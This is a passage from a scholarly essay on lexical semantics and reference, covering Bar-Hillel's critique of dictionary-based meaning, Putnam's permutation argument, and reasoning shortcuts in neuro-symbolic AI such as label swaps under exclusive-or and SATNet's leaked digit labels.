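Another proposal is to put a marker (Transitive) in the entry for "is warmer than". The marker has no effect unless the program also has a rule that uses it, such as one that derives R(A, C) from R(A, B) and R(B, C) whenever the entry for R contains (Transitive). Projection rules work within a single sentence, whereas this rule derives one sentence from two others. The five-line knowledge base about canaries likewise needed rules for IS-A and HAS before it produced any conclusions. Bar-Hillel said that dictionaries fail "in principle, by their very form". This is correct if only projection rules accompany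 them, but too strong if the theory may include other rules that use the entries, because an entry could then record that a relation is transitive.

Converse pairs are easier for a dictionary. Suppose the entries for "buy" and "sell" both describe an exchange of goods for money, with separate places for the person who gives up the goods and the person who receives them. "Ann buys a car from Bob" and "Bob sells a car to Ann" then have the same structure, so the theory needs no postulate to connect them. Schank's ATRANS treated giving and getting this way. The entries must record who does what, and Weinreich complained in Las Vegas that Katz and Fodor's theory did not. By his account, it gave "Cats chase mice" and "Mice chase cats" the same meaning, because both contain the same word meanings and the rules for combining them erased the difference in syntax.

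### Defining hyponymy by synonymy

Bar-Hillel also thought that linguists had wrongly concentrated on synonymy rather than hyponymy. Synonymy holds in both directions, whereas hyponymy does not, because canaries are birds but not all birds are canaries. He concluded that defining hyponymy in terms of synonymy is "either impossible or in any case very hard", although synonymy can be defined in terms of hyponymy.

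He is right about synonymy by itself. Consider "canary", "bird" and "stone", no two of which are synonymous. A definition that used only this information would have to treat "canary" and "bird" in the same way as "canary" and "stone". But speakers can also judge combinations of words, and that is enough for a definition:

B includes A if and only if "A and B" is synonymous with "A".

The phrase "canary and bird", applied to something that is both, means the same as "canary" but not the same as "bird". So "bird" includes "canary", but not the other way around. The asymmetry arises because we compare the combined phrase with only one of its parts. Similarly, in set theory, A is a subset of B exactly when A ∩ B = A.

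Thirteen years before the talk, Carnap had observed in print that in a language with the postulate that ravens are black, "a is a raven and a is black" is equivalent to "a is a raven". Katz used the same device to define redundancy. A phrase made up of a modifier and a main word, such as "naked nude", is redundant if it is synonymous with its main word. Katz wanted to show that redundancy belongs to semantics, but his definition also answers Bar-Hillel, because a theory that gives the right results about synonymy for combined expressions already gives the right results about hyponymy.

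The definition extends to sentences, so that P implies Q if "P and Q" is synonymous with "P". By this test, adding "and A is warmer than C" to Bar-Hillel's two premises should leave their meaning unchanged. Katz and Fodor's rules cannot produce this result, because they delete added information only if it is already present, and neither premise relates A to C. Katz could not solve the problem by counting sentences as synonymous whenever they are true in the same circumstances, because he insisted that different truths of arithmetic differ in meaning even though they all hold in every possible world. His strict notion of synonymy therefore covers conclusions whose sense is part of the sense of the premises, as with bachelors and males, but not the conclusion about A and C.

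Bar-Hillel was wrong to think that linguists' interest in synonymy kept them from explaining hyponymy. His example of "is warmer than" is the better argument, because it involves an inference that containment of senses does not explain.

### Theoretical terms and incomplete meanings

Bar-Hillel's remaining argument concerned theoretical terms, the words whose use depends on a scientific theory. He said their meaning depends on all the theory's postulates together, so trying to express it in a single dictionary entry may be wrong in principle. He told the audience the issue was too technical to discuss there.

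In Newton's mechanics, for example, a dictionary might define "force" as whatever accelerates a mass and "mass" as resistance to being accelerated by a force, but readers would need to understand each term to understand the other. The second law of motion relates force and mass to acceleration, and other laws, such as the law of gravitation, relate these terms to still others. A lexicographer could copy all the laws into the entry for each term, but the reader would then be learning the theory.

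This is plausible for physics, but it also raises a problem for meaning rules. Newton's laws predict how bodies will move, and observations could contradict those predictions. If the laws also give "force" and "mass" their meaning, the same sentences are both meaning rules and factual claims.

Carnap had dealt with a small case of this. He considered words for dispositions, which we often introduce by describing tests. Suppose we introduce "magnetic" with two tests of the form he discussed:

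- If an object is near iron filings and the filings jump towards it, it is magnetic.
- If an object is near a compass needle and the needle does not move, it is not magnetic.

Each test looks like a partial definition of "magnetic". Together they imply that no object both attracts the filings and leaves the needle still, which an experiment might refute. Carnap's solution was to adopt only F → T as a postulate, where F is this factual claim and T is the pair of tests. The postulate is that if no object gives conflicting results, both tests are correct. It implies nothing about how filings and needles behave, so it contributes only to the meaning of "magnetic", and F remains a separate claim about the world. The method works when the author of a formal language decides which sentences are postulates, but it does not show which part of an existing physics textbook is meaning and which part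 is fact.

Bar-Hillel also thought that a language's meaning rules could be incomplete at any given time. In his example, "Misery loves company", the rules for "A loves B" might assign a meaning only when A is human. The sentence would then have no meaning yet, which he distinguished from being meaningless, because speakers could later add a rule for it without changing the old ones. In Katz and Fodor's theory, restricting "loves" to human subjects would make the sentence anomalous. Weinreich also objected to this, arguing that people regularly use and understand words in deviant ways, and that a dictionary listing all such uses in advance would have to be infinite.

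### Meaning rules and facts

Every step of the main argument assumes that some inferences depend on meaning and others on facts. Bar-Hillel's definition of hyponymy shows why this distinction is hard to state. According to the talk, "A" is hyponymous to "B" if anything with property A also has property B, but not the reverse. Everyone who walked on the Moon in the 1960s was American, so by this definition "person who walked on the Moon in the 1960s" is hyponymous to "American", even though being American is not part of the phrase's meaning. To exclude such cases, the definition needs the qualification "because of what the words mean", which critics attacked.

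Carnap could avoid the problem because he was describing languages that somebody constructs. He considered an author who wants a predicate R to correspond to "raven" and must choose between two meanings. Under the stronger meaning, only something black can count as a raven, so the author adds the postulate that all ravens are black. Under the weaker one, the author may believe that all ravens are black, but the meaning allows for exceptions. Carnap regarded the choice as the author's decision and saw no point in basing it on a survey of how people use "raven". White ravens do exist, and birdwatchers who call them ravens are using the weaker meaning.

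Bar-Hillel did not have this freedom. He regarded the meaning rules of English as empirical findings, so there had to be facts about meaning for linguists to discover. The philosopher W. V. Quine had argued in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951) that nobody had adequately explained what it is for a sentence to be true by virtue of meaning. Katz reconstructs Quine's argument as a search through the three places where such an explanation might be found.

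1. Definitions do not help, whether they report existing usage, refine it or introduce abbreviations.
2. Logicians' postulates specify which sentences are analytic, but do not explain what it is for a sentence to be analytic.
3. Linguists' tests, in which one expression replaces another, lead in a circle when linguists use them to explain sameness of meaning.

Katz finds the second point convincing. Bar-Hillel's meaning rules face the same objection, since adding the transitivity of "warmer" to a list does not explain why it belongs there. Katz rejects the conclusion Quine drew from the third point, because he thinks Quine took his standard from the linguists of the time, who required every concept to be built from observed patterns in speech. Later linguists justified concepts such as "grammatical" by how well theories using them predicted speakers' judgements, and Katz thought "synonymous"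 could be justified in the same way. This is a reasonable defence of semantics as a science, but its strength depends on whether speakers' judgements about meaning are stable enough to predict, and it does not guarantee a clear answer in every case.

In 1954 Bar-Hillel urged linguists to adopt the methods of logicians such as Carnap. The linguist Noam Chomsky replied a year later that these methods would not help them decide which inferences to include. Bar-Hillel would presumably want "Socrates is a man" to imply that Socrates is a rational animal, but perhaps not that he has two legs. He would not want "Someone put a dry twig in the fire" to imply that the twig will burn. Chomsky noted that Carnap left it to convention whether a language's rules include physical laws as well as logical ones. A linguist describing English has no such choice. Chomsky objected to unexplained lists of rules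 because they are arbitrary, not because they are long.

Carnap (1955), in *Meaning and synonymy in natural languages*, took up Bar-Hillel's appeal and tried to show that the concepts could apply to ordinary speech. He proposed that linguists investigate a word's intension, the condition a thing must meet for the word to apply to it, by asking speakers about imaginary cases as well as real ones. They might ask whether a white bird that hatched from a raven's egg would be a raven. Carnap argued that even a robot's words could have intensions, so intensions in his sense do not depend on a speaker's private mental images. His test gives usable answers when speakers agree. A follower of Quine would reply that people who deny that the white bird is a raven may be relying on their beliefs about ravens, and that their answers do not separate those beliefs from what they mean by the word.

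Even Bar-Hillel's favourite example is less clear than he suggested. If "A is warmer than B" means that heat would flow from A to B on contact, its transitivity is a matter of physics, since experiments could have found heat flowing in a circle among three objects. If it means that A has a higher temperature on a numerical scale, its transitivity follows from the ordering of numbers. English speakers used "warmer" long before anyone distinguished these two ideas.

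The negative part of Bar-Hillel's argument survives this objection. A program with only a dictionary and projection rules will not conclude that A is warmer than C, whether what it lacks counts as meaning or as fact. The objection does more damage to his proposal for a better theory, because without a boundary between meaning and fact, linguists could not tell when their list of meaning rules was complete. The distinction also affects how a program should respond to a reliable report of a white raven. If the program stores "Ravens are black" as a meaning rule, it should reject the report's use of the word "raven", but if it stores the sentence as a fact, it should give the sentence up.

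### "The box was in the pen"

Bar-Hillel's best-known example comes from a different argument, in a report on machine translation that he circulated in 1959 and published in 1960. The example describes a boy called John who finds the toy box he was looking for, and it includes the sentence "The box was in the pen". Bar-Hillel claimed that English readers see that the pen must be an enclosure for small children, not a writing tool. He held that no program could do the same, because readers rely on what they know about the sizes of things, and he dismissed the idea of giving a computer all such knowledge as unrealistic.

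The choice depends on two premises. The first is that a thing is smaller than whatever it is inside, which is arguably part of the meaning of "in". The second is that toy boxes are larger than writing pens, which is a fact about those objects. Someone who had seen only tiny toy boxes might doubt the second premise without misunderstanding any English word. A complete list of meaning rules would therefore supply only the first. This argument concerns knowledge of the world, while the 1965 argument concerned an inference that was supposed to need no such knowledge.

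Bar-Hillel criticised programs that chose a word's sense by checking which thesaurus headings it shared with the words around it. He pointed out that such a program would correctly translate "pen" into French as *plume* in "The pen was in the inkstand". It would also use *plume*, wrongly, in "The inkstand was in the pen", because the neighbouring words are the same.

Margaret Masterman of the Cambridge Language Research Unit, which was developing such a program, replied within months in *Fictitious Sentences in Language* (1959). She said that English speakers did not understand "The box was in the pen" when they heard it. She thought Bar-Hillel had made an artificial sentence by swapping the nouns in an ordinary one. She would accept a counterexample only if it came from a real text, with at least a page of context, and if people could translate it.

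Masterman nevertheless wrote a longer context for the sentence, in the style of a child psychiatrist's lecture, in which John's mother tidies his box into his play-pen. A program could search this text for its most frequent words and phrases, which would include "pen", "play-pen" and "in the pen". A thesaurus method would determine the sense of "pen" at the first occurrence of "in the pen", and the program would then use that sense throughout the translation. Masterman advised turning the machine into a sociologist, who observes how people use words, instead of a mathematician.

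Her demand for real texts makes sense if the aim is to estimate how often translation programs will fail. But Bar-Hillel had claimed that no program could succeed, and a constructed sentence is a fair test of that claim. Her method also depends on the context she wrote, in which the word "play-pen" occurs before the ambiguous sentence. In Bar-Hillel's version, "pen" occurs only once, so counting words does not help. The method would fail, too, on a text in which John puts a pen in his box and his mother then puts the box in his pen.

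Current language models routinely translate the passage and new sentences of the same kind correctly. Bar-Hillel predicted that no program could do this, and he was wrong. His own sentence is now a poor test, because it has been discussed for decades in the kind of text the models train on. A correct translation also does not show how a model produced it. The model might represent the sizes of boxes and pens, or it might rely on a more elaborate version of Masterman's word patterns.

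### Inference without reference

Bar-Hillel still held the same view of dictionaries in February 1972, when he spoke at a colloquium in Bonn. In the published version, *Problems of linguistic semantics from the standpoint of the philosophy and methodology of language* (Bar-Hillel, 1974), he wrote that people should by then recognise that dictionaries and projection rules are "far from sufficient". He noted that Katz's new book, *Semantic Theory*, still relied on them. He acknowledged that researchers were no closer to agreeing on what form the additional rules should take. In Las Vegas he had recommended letting the rules take whatever form suited each problem and looking for a more manageable set later.

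A program that had every meaning rule of English could draw every inference that depends on meaning, including the one from A to C. But this would not show that its symbol for "warmer" refers to a relation between temperatures. The two postulates for "warmer" are equally true of "heavier" and "older", and adding more rules would connect the word to other words whose reference is just as unsettled. Carnap was explicit that he gave no rules specifying which properties "bachelor" and "married" stand for, because he needed none to explain truth by virtue of meaning. He wrote that such rules become necessary only for explaining truth that depends on facts.

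## Why rules of inference leave reference open

Some philosophers would say that a program with every meaning rule of English has everything that meaning requires. On their view, a term's meaning is its inferential role, the pattern of inferences in which sentences containing it serve as premises or conclusions. Logical words fit this view best. People seem to understand "and" completely if they infer "it is cold" from "it is cold and wet" and accept the whole sentence once they accept both halves. They don't have to find an object that "and" refers to.

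### Meaning as inferential role

The philosophers best known for extending this idea to other words include more than inferences between sentences in a word's role. Gilbert Harman included perception and action, so for him the role of "red" includes the tendency to call things red on seeing them. Ned Block's "Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology" (1986) keeps the role inside the head but adds a second component of meaning that relates the term to things outside. Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), describes roles as rules of a social practice. A speaker who asserts that Tweety is a canary is then committed to the claim that Tweety is a bird, and other speakers may ask for reasons. Brandom's rules also cover what people assert in response to what they see, and what they do as a result of what they assert.

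All three therefore allow for some contact with the world. The five-line knowledge base has only inferences from one stored line to another, so the question is whether this narrower kind of role could give CANARY a referent.

Even for logical words such as "or" and "not", the narrow role does not determine when sentences containing them are true. Carnap showed this for the usual rules of inference in *Formalization of Logic* (1943). Suppose we count a sentence as true only if logic alone can prove it. The rules still lead from truths to truths, because whatever follows from provable sentences is provable. But "It is raining or it is not raining" is then true although neither half is, whereas an ordinary "or" sentence is true only if at least one half is.

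### The problem of holism

If every inference counts towards a term's role, as holists about meaning hold, hardly any two speakers share a meaning. A vet infers from "this is a canary" that the bird could have air-sac mites. A child does not, so "canary" has a different role for each of them. When the child says that canaries never get ill, the vet apparently can't contradict her, because they mean different things by the word. Learning one fact about canaries would also change what the child means by "canary".

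The same thing happens in a knowledge base. If we delete CANARY CAN SING from one of two copies, the role of CANARY differs between them. The role of BIRD also differs, because it includes the link to CANARY, and the difference spreads through BIRD to PENGUIN, ANIMAL and WINGS.

A defender can say that only some inferences count toward meaning, such as the one from "canary" to "bird". Fodor and Lepore pointed out in *Holism* (1992) that this requires the boundary between meaning and fact that Quine had attacked. They also argued that roles do not combine the way meanings do. Someone may infer "dangerous" from "brown cow" because of an unpleasant experience, without inferring it from "brown" or from "cow". The meaning of the phrase depends on the meanings of its words, but this part of its role does not depend on the roles of its words. The natural reply is that the inference to danger does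 not count toward meaning, but this reply requires the same boundary.

Another defence is that communication requires only similar meanings, so it may be enough that the vet and the child agree on most inferences about canaries. But to count the inferences they share, we must already know that the vet's "bird" corresponds to the child's "bird". If somebody had renamed every token in one copy of the knowledge base, we would first need to work out which tokens match.

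Holism is a serious problem for the claim that role is meaning. It is less of a problem for reference, because the vet and the child could refer to the same birds while believing different things about them. We normally assume this when we say that they disagree. If that assumption is right, something other than the full set of a speaker's inferences determines what the speaker is talking about.

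### Putnam's permutation argument

Hilary Putnam used logic to argue that inferences cannot determine reference even when the set of true sentences is complete. An interpretation of a language consists of a collection of objects, an object in the collection for each name to refer to, and, for each predicate, a list of the objects or pairs of objects it applies to. Let π be a permutation, a rule that sends each object in the collection to an object in the same collection so that each is reached exactly once. We can use π to define a new interpretation. If a name referred to d, it now refers to π(d). A predicate R now applies to the pair (π(d), π(e)) exactly when it applied to (d, e) before.

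The proof that every sentence keeps its truth value has three steps.

1. If R(a, b) was true, the pair of objects that "a" and "b" referred to was on the list for R. Both the pair and the list have changed by the same rule, so the new pair is on the new list. If the old pair was not on the old list, the new pair is not on the new one.
2. The truth of a sentence built with "and", "or", "not" or "if" depends only on the truth of its parts, and the parts have not changed.
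3. An object d met a condition under the old interpretation exactly when π(d) meets it under the new one. Because π reaches every object, "everything meets the condition" and "something meets the condition" also keep their truth values.

The hospital log from Bar-Hillel's example can serve as a case with three objects and one relation. Suppose ward A is at 24 degrees, ward B at 21 and ward C at 18. The permutation sends A to B, B to C and C to A.

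| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | New interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "A" | the 24° ward | the 21° ward |
| "B" | the 21° ward | the 18° ward |
| "C" | the 18° ward | the 24° ward |
| "is warmer than" | (24°, 21°), (21°, 18°), (24°, 18°) | (21°, 18°), (18°, 24°), (21°, 24°) |

"A is warmer than B" is still true, because the pair (21°, 18°) is on the new list. "C is warmer than A" is still false. The relation is still transitive, and "One ward is warmer than both of the others" is still true. But two of the three pairs on the new list put a colder ward before a warmer one, so "is warmer than" no longer stands for being warmer. Each permutation of the objects gives a different interpretation of this log. Three objects have six permutations, counting the one that moves nothing, and ten objects have 3,628,800.

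We could read the canary lines as being about taxis only because we happened to find another subject with the same pattern. Permuting the original objects always works and doesn't require another subject.

A reinterpretation can vary with the circumstances, so the agreement between the two interpretations need not depend on the actual temperatures, and could hold even if ward C caught fire. Putnam shows how in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), using the sentence "A cat is on a mat". If some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" to trees. If some cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, the words apply to cats and mats as usual. In all other circumstances, they apply to cherries and quarks. The reinterpreted sentence is true in exactly the possible circumstances in which the ordinary one is true. Matching the truth conditions of whole sentences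 therefore doesn't settle what their words refer to.

As Tim Button explains in PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument*, Putnam used the result to argue against metaphysical realism, the view that the world fixes whether our sentences are true, regardless of how we could find out. He did not believe that "cat" might refer to cherries. In *Models and Reality* (1980), he concluded that understanding a language consists in knowing how to verify or prove its sentences.

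### Observation and "more theory"

Putnam argued that adding observations does not fix reference, because observations can only require certain sentences to be true. With a thermometer in each ward, for example, it must be true that the instrument in ward A shows 24 at noon, but we can reinterpret "instrument" and "shows" along with the rest. Including what a measuring device would have shown if someone had moved it slightly does not help either, he argued, because "would have" also needs an interpretation, and nothing in the theory or the observations supplies a unique one.

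The argument works only if every word is open to reinterpretation at once. Bas van Fraassen shows this in *Putnam's Paradox* with the word "water". If there are only finitely many water molecules, and "water" already denotes water, a theory that requires infinitely many of them is false however we interpret its other words. Putnam can avoid this result only by insisting that the evidence does not fix the reference of "water". He has some reason to do so, because people have classified only finitely many things as water or not water, and an interpretation could count the rest either way.

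The number of alternatives falls quickly once something fixes a few references. If the names "A" and "B" are fixed to the right two of the three wards, the only permutation left is the one that moves nothing. If seven of ten objects are fixed, six permutations remain.

In the 1980s Lewis proposed that some properties are more natural than others, and that natural ones are better candidates for being what our words mean. Mass and charge are perfectly natural, and other properties are less natural the longer it takes to define them in such terms. On his view, the correct interpretation best combines making our theory true with assigning natural properties to its predicates. In the hospital example, being warmer is a better candidate than the relation on the new list, which we can hardly describe except by going through the pairs. If "is warmer than" stands for being warmer, the true sentences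 in the log also determine which ward each name refers to.

Putnam's general reply to such proposals was that they only add more theory. If we add "our predicates refer to natural properties" to our beliefs, a permutation can reinterpret "refer" and "natural" so that the added sentence is true under the unwanted interpretation. He made the same objection to causal theories of reference, arguing that it is as hard to explain how "causes" has a definite referent as how "cat" has one.

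Lewis was right that this answer confuses two requirements. He claimed that a correct interpretation has to assign natural properties, not that it has to make a sentence about natural properties true. Similarly, reinterpreting the sentence "This thermometer is wired to ward A" doesn't change which ward the wire runs to. If causes fix reference, they do so whether or not anybody has a theory about them.

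This reply shows that something outside the sentences could fix reference, but not that naturalness does. Naturalness also cannot settle reference when the candidates are about equally natural. If the warmest ward happens to be the oldest and the coolest the newest, "is older than" fits the log as well as "is warmer than". Lewis would point to further true sentences, perhaps about radiators, that fit only one of the two relations.

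### Hayes's dense axioms

The computer scientist Patrick Hayes relied on more sentences of this kind. His "Naive Physics Manifesto" (1978) proposed writing down in logic what ordinary people know about the physical world, including liquids, containers, shapes and how objects support one another. He wanted many facts for each concept, because a sparse set of axioms does not fix what its tokens mean.

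The knowledge base about canaries is very sparse, with five lines for six tokens and three relations. If we add that birds hatch from eggs and that canaries eat seeds, we can no longer read it as about taxis, at least while "egg" and "seed" keep their ordinary meanings. Further facts would make it harder to swap the canary and penguin tokens unnoticed. Hayes was right that a denser knowledge base rules out rival subjects whose facts form a different pattern.

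Adding axioms does not exclude permutations, because the proof works for any number of axioms. It also leaves interpretations about other subjects. Any consistent theory in first-order logic, the standard logic of "every" and "some", has an interpretation whose objects are built from symbols. If such a theory has infinite interpretations, it can't fix how many objects there are. Putnam begins with the best-known example. Set theory proves that there are too many real numbers to pair off with the whole numbers, yet it has an interpretation with no more objects than there are whole numbers. In a revised manifesto of 1985, Hayes suggested that connecting some tokens to a robot's sensors and limbs might exclude the unwanted interpretations. Those connections would be physical, like the thermometer's wire, rather than additional axioms.

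### "No notation without denotation"

Two years after proposing the renaming test, McDermott (1978) argued in *Tarskian Semantics, or No Notation Without Denotation!* that designers should state what each symbol in a program denotes and how the denotation of a complex expression depends on its parts. They should do so precisely enough to check whether their rules of inference lead from truths to truths. The paper could be read as demanding that the symbols have a real connection to the world, but McDermott's request was more modest.

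His main example uses PTRANS, the symbol in Schank's notation for moving a physical object. Suppose a PTRANS expression means that someone has at some time moved a thing from one place to another. One clearly correct rule is that if x has moved y to v, then y has at some time been at v. To express that nothing moves unless somebody moves it, a designer might also write the rule that if y has been somewhere other than v, and x has never moved y to v, then y has never been at v. This rule is false because somebody else may have moved y there, but the error is hard to see in the notation until we spell out what the symbols mean.

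McDermott found a worse case in the AMORD system, whose users could define a symbol SHOW to mark the program's current goals. He imagined an insurance company with the rule that if anyone is interested in John Doe's health, the program cancels his policy. If an employee asked the program whose health is bad, it would cancel Doe's policy. McDermott thought this happened because nobody had said exactly what SHOW means when the question contains a variable. He also dismissed KRL, an ambitious notation of the time, as "a castle in air" because nobody could tell whether two of its expressions contradicted each other.

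He added that no one wanted to put this semantics into a robot's head. It was "for our use, as a tool in analyzing knowledge representations". A designer who says that CANARY denotes canaries can then check whether the rules about canaries are correct, which is useful. But the same rules are also correct under any permutation of a correct interpretation, so the check can't show that the program's token is connected to canaries by anything other than the designer's statement.

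### Exclusive-or with the labels swapped

In practice, engineers can hold fixed some things that Putnam would let us reinterpret. In a neuro-symbolic system, a neural network turns an image into symbols, and the system applies logical rules to those symbols to derive an answer. The images come from the world, and people supply the correct answers during training. They usually don't supply the correct symbols, because labelling every one is expensive. Training therefore rewards the network for any symbols that yield the right answer under the rules.

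Suppose the input is two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, and the rule is exclusive-or. The answer is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same.

| Digits in the images | Correct reading | Swapped reading | Answer from either reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 gets all the answers right. More examples would not rule out this swap, since the table already contains every case. Someone who inspected the network and trusted the names of its symbols would get every digit wrong.

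Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, call this a reasoning shortcut, which they define as a system giving accurate answers that comply with its rules while "grounding concepts incorrectly". By grounding they mean the step from image to symbol, which is narrower than whatever gives a symbol its reference. In their example, a self-driving car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Because the rule requires the same action for both, a network can confuse them and still stop whenever it should. If engineers then reuse the network in an ambulance, which may drive through red lights in an emergency, it could mistake a pedestrian for a red light and drive on.

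Here the swap is an error and not just another way of describing the system. The images cause the network's symbols and so connect them to the world, but nothing in training made this connection match the names that the programmers gave the symbols. The error comes from a symmetry in the rules, since exclusive-or gives the same answer when we exchange 0 and 1 in its inputs. Putnam's permutations need no such symmetry, because they adjust the predicates as well. A neuro-symbolic system keeps the rules and answers fixed, so a richer set of rules can remove the wrong readings, much as Hayes hoped.

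### Counting shortcuts

Let g be the true values in an image, such as (0, 1), and α(g) the values the network reads. Let β(g) be the answer the rules give for the values g. A shortcut is a reading α that is wrong for some values but satisfies β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in training. The number of shortcuts is the number of readings that satisfy this equation, minus one for the correct reading.

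The exclusive-or of two digits is 0 for the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1), and 1 for (0, 1) and (1, 0). A network that processes both images together can read each pair as either of the two pairs that give the right answer. With two choices for each of the four pairs, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible readings, of which one is correct and 15 are shortcuts. If the network has to read each image separately with the same component, the only shortcut left is to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. If the component read every digit as 0, for example, the network would always answer 0, which is wrong for (0, 1) and (1, 0).

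In general, if M combinations of values lead to the same answer, they multiply the number of readings by M to the power M. In a version of the driving task with green lights, red lights and pedestrians, one of the eight combinations permits driving and seven require stopping. This gives 7⁷ − 1 = 823,542 shortcuts, even if all eight combinations occur in training.

Changing the rule can matter more than changing the amount of data. Wang and colleagues proved in 2023 that when the same component reads each image separately, training on answers alone can be enough if repeating a different value always gives a different answer. Addition meets this condition, because 0 + 0 = 0 and 1 + 1 = 2. Two-digit exclusive-or does not, because 0, 0 and 1, 1 both give 0. Three-digit exclusive-or does, because three 0s give 0 and three 1s give 1. But a network that is free to read the three images together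 has 4⁸ − 1 = 65,535 shortcuts on that task. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) reports that DeepProbLog, a well-known neuro-symbolic system, reached high accuracy on three-digit exclusive-or but learned the wrong digits.

### Which remedies help

Marconato, Vergari and Teso (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, traced shortcuts to four conditions: the rules, the combinations that occur in training, what training rewards, and which readings the network can learn. Each can be changed. In a small example from the 2025 survey, the training set has only two sums, a 4 and a 5 that add up to 9, and a 3 and a 2 that add up to 5. The network reads each image separately as a digit from 0 to 9. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so sixty readings fit the training set. In one of them, the network reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4.

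| What training requires | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| Correct sums | 60 |
| Correct sums, and a different value for each of the four digits | 36 |
| Correct sums, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| Correct sums and products | 4 |
| Correct sums and products, and whether the first digit is larger | 1 |
| Correct sums, with two more examples: 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 |

Researchers get roughly the second row by also training the network to rebuild the image from its symbols, which it cannot do if it reads a 2 and a 5 as the same digit. This training rules out readings that merge digits but not those that swap them, like the swap in exclusive-or. For these two examples, training on both sums and products also leaves swaps possible, because neither operation depends on the order of the digits. A network could read 4 as 5 and 5 as 4, and it could swap 3 and 2 in the same way.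 Marconato and colleagues write, however, that sums and products together leave only the correct reading.

The last row shows why well-chosen examples can narrow reference as much as extra rules can. Only 5 + 5 = 10 constrains a single digit by itself, but once it fixes the 5, the other sums fix the 8's missing part, then the 4, then the 2.

The most direct remedy is to label some of the symbols. Marconato and colleagues report that this prevented all shortcuts on tasks with digits and with simple geometric scenes. So did a method that gives the network only a few labelled examples of each concept and has it classify new images by their similarity to these. Neither method prevented all shortcuts on BDD-OIA, a set of real driving scenes. By the August 2026 version of their survey, researchers had tried four of the ten listed remedies on that task, and all four had failed. Labels also have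 a weakness in principle, because a sufficiently flexible network can fit every labelled combination of concepts and still misread the others, and the number of combinations doubles with each new yes-or-no concept.

Without labels, one can train several networks and compare the symbols they assign to the same inputs. If the networks all answer correctly but assign different symbols, they can't all have the symbols right. Agreement is little evidence that the symbols are right, because the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

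According to the survey, He and Li proved in 2025 that a task of this kind is learnable exactly when only one assignment of values satisfies all its constraints. If several do, even infinite data would not help. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) shows that deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A shortcut is easy to check once found, but no known method can efficiently confirm in every case that none exists. Finding the smallest set of rules to add to eliminate shortcuts is also hard (NP-hard). The paper gives a procedure that adds rules one at a time until no shortcuts remain, and a simple preliminary test. If swapping two values turns one permitted reading into another, the rules have a shortcut. Rules that pass this test can still have shortcuts, because not every shortcut is a simple swap.

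### SATNet and visual Sudoku

So far the rules came from a programmer, but *SATNet* (2019) introduced a component that learns logical rules from examples. Its most striking test was Sudoku with images of handwritten digits in place of numbers. The system trained on 9,000 boards and their solutions, learned both to read the digits and to complete the grid, and solved 63.2% of new boards. This was 85% of the best score its developers thought possible, given that a digit reader makes occasional mistakes and one mistake can ruin a board. The network seemed to have learned what the digits were from the logic of the puzzle.

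*Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang et al., 2020) re-examined the result. It reports that the system did much better on the boards it had trained on, solving 93.6% of them, and that it solved 98.3% of new boards when given numbers instead of images. More importantly, it found that the training data revealed which digit each image showed. The solution to a Sudoku repeats the numbers already on the board, about 36 of the 81, so each solution contained the correct label for every handwritten digit, and the network could learn to recognize the digits directly from those labels.

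*Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet* (2021) measured how much depended on this.

| SATNet's training data | Boards solved | Cells correct | Handwritten digits read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the labels | 66.5% | 98.8% | 99.0% |
| Without the labels | 0% | 11.2% | 11.6% |

Guessing among nine digits would get about 11% right, so without the labels the network had learned nothing useful. This differs from a reasoning shortcut, in which a system reaches the right answers using the wrong symbols. We can relabel the digits in a finished Sudoku grid in any of 362,880 ways and it will still obey the rules. But the training data gave the answers for the blank cells as ordinary numbers, so a system that applied the rules to consistently misread digits would fill those cells with the wrong numbers. The training data therefore contained the information needed to read the digits, but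 SATNet failed to use it.

The 2021 work proposed a repair that first groups the images by appearance and then learns which group goes with which number. Without the leaked labels, the repair came close to the original score, but it solved none of the boards when *Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer* (2023) tested it on a harder collection. That paper's own network, which passes its results through the same layers repeatedly, solved 93.5% of the original boards without the leaked labels. Networks can therefore learn to read symbols from their role in a puzzle, provided that the puzzle and the answers together allow only one reading.

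### Variables recovered up to permutation

Most language models have no separate set of rules with named symbols, but attempts to find their internal variables face a related limit. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that methods with mathematical guarantees typically recover such variables only up to permutation and rescaling. Permutation matters little here because it changes only the order in which the variables appear. The problem is worse when two concepts always change together in the data, as a text's topic and whether its tone is positive might, because no method can then recover them separately from that data.

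They compare this with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. The driving network's confusion of pedestrians with red lights was hidden in the same way, because every answer it gave under the original rule was correct. The ambulance rule was the first to treat pedestrians and red lights differently.

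## Reference from matching structure

A program's inferences depend on relations among its own tokens, and many interpretations preserve those relations. Some philosophers hold that a set of internal items can refer to a set of things because the relations among the items match the relations among the things. For example, the dots on a road map stand for towns partly because dots that are close together correspond to towns that are close together.

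Philosophers call this mirroring a structural correspondence. It is an assignment of items to things under which some relation among the items has the same pattern as some relation among the things. Suppose a network contains the vectors u = (0, 0), v = (3, 0) and w = (3, 4), which are 3, 4 and 5 units apart. A region has three towns. Harbour is 30 km from Mill, Mill is 40 km from Abbey, and Harbour is 50 km from Abbey. If we assign u to Harbour, v to Mill and w to Abbey, every pair of vectors x and y satisfies

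‖x − y‖ = D(f(x), f(y)) / 10

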